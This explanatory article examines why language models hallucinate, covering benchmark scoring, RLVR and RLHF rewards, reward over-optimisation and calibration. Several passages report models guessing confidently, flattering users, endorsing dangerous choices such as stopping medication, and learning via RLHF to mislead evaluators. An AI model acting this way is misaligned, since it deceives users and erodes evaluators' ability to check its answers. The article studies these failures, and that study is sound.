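On accuracy, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, compared with 21% for o4-mini. If each wrong answer lost more than 0.082 points, about a twelfth of a point, GPT-5-mini would rank first.

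OpenAI's post reproduces figures that OpenAI had already published for the two models. In those figures, GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini) got 22% right and 26% wrong and left 52% unanswered, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-mini's accuracy differs by six points between the two runs, which is more than the gap between the models in either run, so o4-mini's lead in accuracy means little. But the difference in error rates is about 50 points in both runs.

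The models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the comparison alone can't show that guessing produced o4-mini's lead. But the lead disappeared when Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, which supports that explanation. GPT-5-mini isn't especially cautious either. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, it would score −4.8 points per 100 questions, while a model that left the whole test blank would score 0.

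### How the influential benchmarks score "I don't know"

To find out how common bad scoring rules are, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten separate evaluations behind four leaderboards that developers and journalists follow, as they stood in mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses conversations with real users and gives minimal credit.

The nine benchmarks withhold credit for admitting uncertainty in different ways. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR and the hardest level of the MATH competition problems compare the model's answer with a reference answer. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming problems taken from GitHub, and a patch that fails gets the same score as a reply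 that the model could not find the fault. Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions from dozens of fields, also reports a calibration error, but its main score is accuracy.

Several of these tests use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A guess's expected score is therefore slightly higher than its chance of being right.

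The review is small, and the people who did it were looking for support for their own argument, but its central finding is easy to check because the scoring rules are public. The choice of leaderboards is a bigger concern. HELM, the project behind one of them, contains hundreds of evaluations, a fraction of which accept "I don't know". Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. So developers do measure wrong answers, but the best-known rankings mostly ignore them.

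### From the leaderboard to the model

Scoring affects what users read partly because developers keep the candidate models and methods that score well. If two candidates have learned the same facts, but training happened to make one more likely to guess, that one tends to score higher on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. On SimpleQA, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models they tested, by 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who went by accuracy alone would reject the method for all four models.

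This shows that accuracy scores can count against a useful change, but not how often developers have rejected one for this reason. Nobody outside the companies knows how they weigh a lower accuracy score against fewer errors, and nobody has developed the same model twice under different leaderboards to compare the results.

### What a right-or-wrong reward does in training

A developer can also use right-or-wrong scoring more directly, as the reward in RLVR, so that the score changes the parameters at every training step.

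A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose a group of eight has one lucky right guess, four wrong guesses and three replies of "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. The right guess is 7/8 above the average, and the other seven replies are each 1/8 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, and it can never reinforce "I don't know", because a reward of zero is never above the average.

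Rewarding the lucky guess makes that answer more likely, which is harmless because the answer is right. It may also make the model readier to answer questions in general, which does harm when it has no good answer. How much training on one question affects answers to others depends on the model. Bottman and Oblomkov measured something similar in a 3-billion-parameter model that had to say whether a conclusion followed from given rules. Before reinforcement learning began, an update on problems where the conclusion followed shifted the model's verdict on problems where it didn't about as much as an update on problems of the second kind did. Their model was choosing between two verdicts rather than deciding whether to abstain, so this is only an analogy.

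### Refusal before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

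Shi and colleagues then gave the models unanswerable questions. Some were word problems missing a necessary fact, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. On 600 of the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of these problems after training. On all three sets of unanswerable questions, every model refused less often after training.

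All the training problems in this experiment had answers, so the models never earned a reward for inventing a missing fact. They learned to answer solvable problems and then did the same with unsolvable ones. This is consistent with the mechanism in GRPO, although Shi and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO.

In another version of the training, Shi and colleagues made a tenth of the problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The training was otherwise the same, so mathematics practice alone can't explain the loss of refusals. But the questions and the reward both changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

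In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) come closer to changing only the reward. They trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. All the copies saw the same puzzles and could answer "I don't know", but the penalty for a wrong answer varied between copies. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong, whereas penalties between 1 and 5 brought errors below 2%. The unpenalised run had some slightly different settings because the model needed extra help to keep its answers in the required format. The experiment is still the best evidence here that the reward itself produces guessing.

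Both experiments are limited by their use of small models. Shi and colleagues also counted a refusal only if the model wrote "I don't know" in the box meant for its final answer, so a reply that pointed out the missing fact in other words didn't count. Before this training, the models refused at most about a fifth of the time on average, so the training removed a habit that was already weak.

### One stage at a time

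Real models go through several kinds of fine-tuning. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) could examine which of them reduces abstention because the Allen Institute for AI has released its Tülu 3 models as they stood after each stage. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, drawn from 20 datasets. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight.

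Training on example answers and on preferences generally made the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Tülu models better at abstaining, and RLVR then made them worse. But RLVR was not the only kind of training that reduced abstention. On questions with missing details, abstention already fell sharply during training on examples, before any right-or-wrong reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions.

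They also compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary chatbots they were made from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. This figure is weaker evidence against RLVR than the Tülu comparison, though people often cite it, because one of the two reasoning models, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained, learned to reason by imitating text written by DeepSeek-R1. It was not trained with a right-or-wrong reward at that stage, although it may have picked up habits that R1 learned from one.

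The models seem to detect, at least partly, that these questions have no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models express doubt more often in the reasoning before an answer than in the answer itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but still don't abstain when it can't. If models do detect this, answering anyway is a failure of honesty as well as truthfulness.

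Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately produced the same separation, using a reward that changed a model's answers far more than its internal representations. They rewarded the model for claiming, without proof, that a conclusion followed, and in some runs it ended up making that claim nearly every time. Before this training, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. After training, the same probe still scored true cases higher than false ones at least 92% of the time.

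### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, models trained heavily with RLVR should make more false statements. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers count different things.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. Accuracy rose when developers trained a model on examples of reasoning before applying RLVR. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 28.5% of SimpleQA right, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy mostly fell when developers used RLVR alone, and one 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models trained only to imitate examples of reasoning also did worse on average.

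Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model hallucinates less, though Yao and colleagues treat it that way. A model that starts guessing instead of abstaining will get more answers right and more wrong, as o4-mini did. The increase in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy might reflect better recall, more guessing or both. The steep fall in the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy doesn't have to mean that it guessed more. Yao and colleagues observed that models trained with RLVR alone tended to get stuck in repetitive reasoning or give final answers that didn't match their reasoning.

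*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) measured the share of untruthful answers or false judgements instead. It covers some of the same models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and reports much more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. Both results can be true of the same model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that evidence for more hallucination is growing but that researchers still disagree about models that have gone through the full training sequence.

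The more recent *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) seems to point the other way. It reports that several reasoning models became better at recognising when to abstain after further training, even when the reward was for accuracy alone. Whether this conflicts with the experiment by Shi and colleagues depends on whether abstaining counted as accurate. If a model earns the reward by abstaining on a task that lacks necessary details, abstention is the right answer and the proof doesn't apply. If abstention earned nothing, the result would be evidence that an accuracy reward need not make models abstain less.

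### Objections

Commercial developers mostly keep their reward functions secret, so it is uncertain whether these findings apply to the chatbots people use. OpenAI, for example, may well have penalised wrong answers when it trained GPT-5-mini. Right-or-wrong rewards are in use, since the published recipe for Tülu 3 includes one, and the experiments show how they affect small open models. Applying these results to a particular commercial chatbot is an inference, and a weaker one for newer models, because their developers have read the same papers.

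GPT-5-mini complicates the argument. It left more than half of SimpleQA unanswered at a time when the main leaderboards gave no reward for doing so. Kalai and colleagues can reply that a developer may resist the incentive to guess by accepting lower accuracy, as happened with GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models do rank no answer above a wrong one. The reply is fair, but it weakens the claim. If a company can release a model that abstains so often, the leaderboards don't force anyone to release one that guesses, and other explanations for persistent hallucination deserve more weight.

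A reader could also accept every step of the proof and deny that it explains anything, since showing that guessing is rewarded doesn't show that models guess because of the reward. OpenAI concedes part of this in its post, which says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The abstract of its preprint, published the day before, makes the stronger claim that models hallucinate "because the training and evaluation procedures reward guessing". Controlled experiments support the stronger claim for training, at least in small models. For evaluation, the only evidence so far is the incentive, the scoring rules and a plausible account of how developers use them.

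More capable models will still face questions they can't answer, because developers replace tests that models have mastered with harder ones, and some questions that users ask have no discoverable answer. The problem does shrink on any given test as models improve. In the 100-question example, a model that knew 98 answers would have only two left to guess, and OpenAI says that some models already come close to 100% on SimpleQA.

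Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't explain why models sound confident when they guess. A guess earns the same score whether or not the model admits it is guessing. The models that Shi and colleagues trained could have written any number of doubts before the final boxed answer without losing a point.

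## Helpfulness: what training on demonstrations and human approval rewards

Training for helpfulness is a more likely source of the confident tone than right-or-wrong rewards. A helpful answer meets the asker's need, but developers can't measure that directly, so fine-tuning uses substitutes. When developers train a model on demonstrations, or example answers, the best answer is whatever the demonstrator wrote. In RLHF, it is whatever the reward model predicts people will prefer.

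Training on demonstrations and training on human approval can both reward false statements. A demonstrator may know things that the model doesn't, and a rater may miss a mistake or enjoy being agreed with.

### Demonstrations that go beyond the model's knowledge

Suppose a demonstrator looks up an obscure person's birthday, which was missing from the model's pretraining data, and writes "10 September". Fine-tuning then rewards the model for producing that date. The model could learn the date from this, but it could also learn to name a date whenever someone asks for a birthday, even without any basis for it.

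In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether the second lesson does harm. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model already knew, they first collected 170 of its answers to each question, using ten different prompts and some random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the resulting models on other questions.

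The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had almost no effect on its accuracy. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had lowered its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 37.5% at the earlier stopping point. On questions the base model reliably got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

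Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple regression to these results:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, memorising that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage extended to subjects absent from the fine-tuning data, though the coefficient was smaller (−3.0, compared with −8.3 for subjects in the data). For example, learning unfamiliar facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. This suggests a general habit of answering without knowledge, but some errors may instead come from the model giving newly learned answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites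 evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes the habit more exactly. A model that can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar example can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such examples are generally like. Without using the question, the best it can do is give the single distribution of answers with the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

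They tested the prediction by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first model, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, as the subject became less familiar, the second model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C, while the first model's moved towards an even spread over all four letters.

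The researchers added "I don't know" answers to demonstrations of trivia questions in two ways. When they used these answers for questions unfamiliar to the model, it said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When they used the same number for questions chosen without regard to familiarity, the model said "I don't know" about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. As in pretraining, examples of admitting ignorance help only when they match what the particular model doesn't know.

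Training on demonstrations rewards the wrong behaviour whenever the demonstrator knows the answer and the model doesn't. From the first step, it pushes the model to state an answer it has no basis for, such as a date, rather than admit ignorance. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose and later fell because the model learned the useful examples before the harmful ones. The pattern resembles over-optimisation of a proxy, but this explanation is simpler. Stopping early leaves most of the harmful examples unlearned, though this is harder when a developer trains on many tasks whose accuracy peaks at different times.

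Removing the unknown facts from the demonstrations deals with the fault itself, and it did not reduce accuracy in the experiment. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But keeping only the facts a model is surest of would be a mistake. PaLM 2-S reached 43.6% accuracy when trained on facts it got right some of the time, and 40.5% when trained on facts it always got right. These results come from one model and short answers, and filtering is much harder for a long answer that mixes dozens of facts.

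### From preferences to an over-optimised reward

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a predicted preference:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If people usually choose a particular false answer over a true one, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will give the false answer the higher score.

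Reward models make mistakes of their own. Kang and colleagues trained some to judge whether answers were correct, and found that these models fall back on blind guesses too. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, it learned to rate unfamiliar claims as correct whether or not they were true. Such overestimates did more harm in later reinforcement learning than underestimates, because training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

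Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this search goes wrong. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold reward", as the real goal. They recorded which answer it preferred in each of 100,000 pairs and used those preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

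They tried two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, changes no parameters: the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold reward follows

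best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. Under the second formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

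This is a clear case of an overstretched proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four. Under their assumptions, ordinary noise in the reward model would not make the gold reward fall without something more, such as answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. They had seen very long answers of this kind in other experiments.

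Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't give a higher gold reward at any given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences serve as the goal.

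Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Allowing K to grow much faster than log M therefore brings no further gain in this model and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly: a thousand comparisons give log M = 6.9 and a million give 13.8, so a thousandfold increase raises the limit by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4.

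They checked this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. For the smallest reward model they trained, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiment confirms for newer models that preference data limits how far one can usefully optimise.

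In both experiments, a reward model stands in for people, and its score is correct by definition. The curves can therefore show how a learned reward diverges from approval, but not how approval diverges from truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### What raters reward besides truth

People who compare answers can reward a correct answer only if they recognise it, and qualities that are easier to judge, such as confidence, also affect their choice. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference data used to train chatbots and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers prompted chatbots to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

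Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same bias in reward models. When they attached confidence scores to answers, the models tended to reward high stated confidence whether or not it was justified.

Even a slight preference of this kind can produce a model that almost never hedges. Suppose a model has a confident and a hedged version of the same uncertain answer, and starts out using each half the time. Raters choose the confident version 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The RLHF objective is highest when each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the confident version becomes about 58 times as likely as the hedged one, so the model uses it about 98% of the time.

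Real training stops short of this optimum, and real answers differ in more than tone. But the calculation shows why a bias that looks minor in the preference data can dominate a chatbot's tone. The bias is also a case of misaim, because the confident version of a guess scores higher even before any optimisation.

Raters also reward agreement with the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The chatbots praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, leaned towards answers the user had hinted at and repeated the user's mistakes. They also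 gave up correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. In the most extreme case, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The researchers also wrote sycophantic and truthful replies to users who held common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above a plain truthful correction 95% of the time. Well-argued corrections did much better, but people and the reward model still sometimes rated convincingly written agreement above them.

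RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy, since some was already present before reinforcement learning began. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that instruction tuning, which trains on demonstrations, also increased sycophancy in the PaLM models. Raters don't always prefer flattery, but on questions where they do, the objective itself is wrong. Across all questions, agreement is a usable proxy for quality because users are often right, but strong optimisation increases agreement even where it no longer reflects quality.

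A model can also win approval by making its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

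Here, training relied too heavily on human approval as a proxy for truth, and Gao and colleagues did not examine the gap between the two. An evaluator's verdict is a fair guide to correctness when wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, but it is less reliable once training has selected for wrong answers that get past evaluators. The time limit matters because an evaluator with a whole afternoon would catch more of the errors, but raters who work through thousands of comparisons can't spend that long on each one.

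Other studies of people checking claims give some support. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a finding that help from a language model makes people better at verifying claims, but worse when the model is convincingly wrong. Their own survey suggests that users notice the problem. On a scale from −1 to 1, 193 participants rated chatbots at 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for presenting information without misleading. Nobody checked the answers for truth, so these ratings are only impressions.

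### Sycophancy since 2025

The models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have since replaced them. The clearest sign that the problem persisted came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, and within days users reported that the chatbot praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared case, it congratulated a user on stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

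In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the increase in sycophancy partly to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to the company, this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. Some internal testers had raised concerns before the release, but OpenAI went ahead. Thumbs-up ratings presumably correlate with quality to some degree, so the new reward looks like a proxy that becomes harmful when weighted too heavily. This rests on the company's own account, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the reward's effect.

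Demonstrations can have a similar effect without any reward model. In a controlled experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to write in a warmer style (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*). The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included medical questions and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop in reliability.

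The objective in that experiment rewarded a warm tone and neither rewarded nor penalized truthfulness, yet truthfulness fell. One possible reason is that warmth and blunt correction seldom appear together in human writing, so a model that learns to be warm may become less likely to correct people bluntly.

Benchmarks from 2025 found sycophancy in most of the models they covered, but the headline figures need careful reading. SycEval reported a rate of 58% across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on mathematical and medical questions. That figure counts every change of answer under pressure from the user, most of which were from a wrong answer to a right one. Harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, occurred in about 15% of cases. BrokenMath, which presents models with plausible but false mathematical claims, found that the best model it tested went along with them 29% of the time.

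Developers have also reduced sycophancy deliberately. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023 by training on a small set of artificial examples in which the correct response didn't depend on the user's opinion. Anthropic has stated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on the company's own tests for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia analysed how RLHF amplifies biases in preference data and derived a more general remedy, a correction to the reward that penalises unwarranted agreement. Overall, the evidence suggests that training on approval strongly tends to produce sycophancy, but that developers can weaken this tendency if they measure it.

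### When an error scores higher than "I don't know"

A grading scale can also favor any attempt at an answer over none. WildBench, the benchmark built on real users' conversations, has a language model grade each response out of 10. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way. A fair response with some issues, which can include factual errors or hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. "I don't know" doesn't help the user solve the problem, so it may well score lower than an answer that contains hallucinations.

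Right-or-wrong scoring gives a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", but WildBench's scale can give it a higher score if the rest of the response is passable. In that case, abstaining is never the better choice, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the wording of the scale. They did not measure how the grader treats admissions of ignorance, and a careful reply that explains what is missing might score better than a bare "I don't know".

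The scale is reasonable for many requests. Someone planning a week in Lisbon is better off with a good itinerary that gets one museum's opening hours wrong than with no itinerary. The mistake is using the same scale where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as when someone asks for the dose of a drug and gets a fluent answer with the wrong number.

### What human feedback improved

Training a model to decline has a drawback too, because the model also withholds some answers it could have given correctly. Gekhman and colleagues used a fine-tuning set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about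 36%.

Approval and truth also coincide much of the time, and Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucination. The early evidence came from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check a summary against its source in a minute or two, so one would expect approval to track truth best on these tasks.

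According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base GPT-4 model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. But the same stage of training made the model less well calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice questions, its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share of them that are right, rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

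The multiplication by e^(reward/β) is a plausible but untested explanation. Pretraining rewards a model for giving 70% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time. A reward for preferred answers instead favors choosing the most likely answer every time, which pushes the 70% towards certainty. The reward therefore works against calibration, even where it makes the answers more truthful. The figures describe a single model from 2023.

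## Calibration: training a model to state how likely it is to be right

GPT-4's calibration worsened during reinforcement learning, as measured by the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. Chatbot users see only text, not these probabilities, so if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the chatbot can warn them only by writing something like "I'm 60% sure". Its stated confidence is calibrated if about 60% of the answers it labels 60% are right.

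A model can have calibrated token probabilities and still misstate how likely it is to be right. During pretraining, it learns to write "I'm 90% sure" where people tend to write it, but those people were describing their own knowledge. Token probabilities also depend on wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" 0.25, and none of these is its probability that Paris is the right answer.

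A model with calibrated token probabilities can still make false statements. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to 10 September as someone's birthday and 30% to 11 September, and that these probabilities are correct. If it picks its answer at random according to them, it will answer 11 September 30% of the time. If it can state its confidence, it can answer 10 September every time and add that it is 70% sure.

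### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence in each answer. It gets four of the first five right and two of the last five. There are three common ways to score these confidences.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the model states 90% for each of the first five answers and 60% for each of the last five, its Brier score is

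(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.225

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence, usually into ten bins. It takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, if the answers are split equally between two bins with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the ECE is 0.15.

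AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Confidence stated for the first five and last five answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
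| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 98% | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.71 |

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence scores are no more useful than a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day. Another model might assign 99% to answers that are right 80% of the time and 98% to answers that are right 40% of the time. It is badly overconfident, but it ranks its answers as well as a model that assigns 80% and 40%. Developers can correct the overconfidence without retraining the model. They compare its stated confidence with its results on a separate set of questions, then replace 99% with 80% and 98% with 40%. This method can't help the model that always assigns 60%, because it gives right and wrong answers the same number.

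Both faults worsen the Brier score. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the true probability. In the table, the model that states 80% and 40%, the actual shares of right answers, has the lowest Brier score.

### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

Training can improve stated confidence only if something inside the model indicates whether an answer is likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a signal in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "True". For their largest models, these probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were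 good on questions similar to those in training, but less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Some of the model's internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, make it decline to answer by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this default. So the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model invented an answer about Batkin.

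The mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. This suggests that a model is more likely to say false things about people it has a little information about than about people whose names it doesn't recognise. But the researchers examined only a few prompts about people in a single model, so their work doesn't show what share of hallucinations arises this way.

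Inconsistency in a model's written answers is also a sign of ignorance, because a model that is guessing is less likely to give the same answer twice. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA relied on this.

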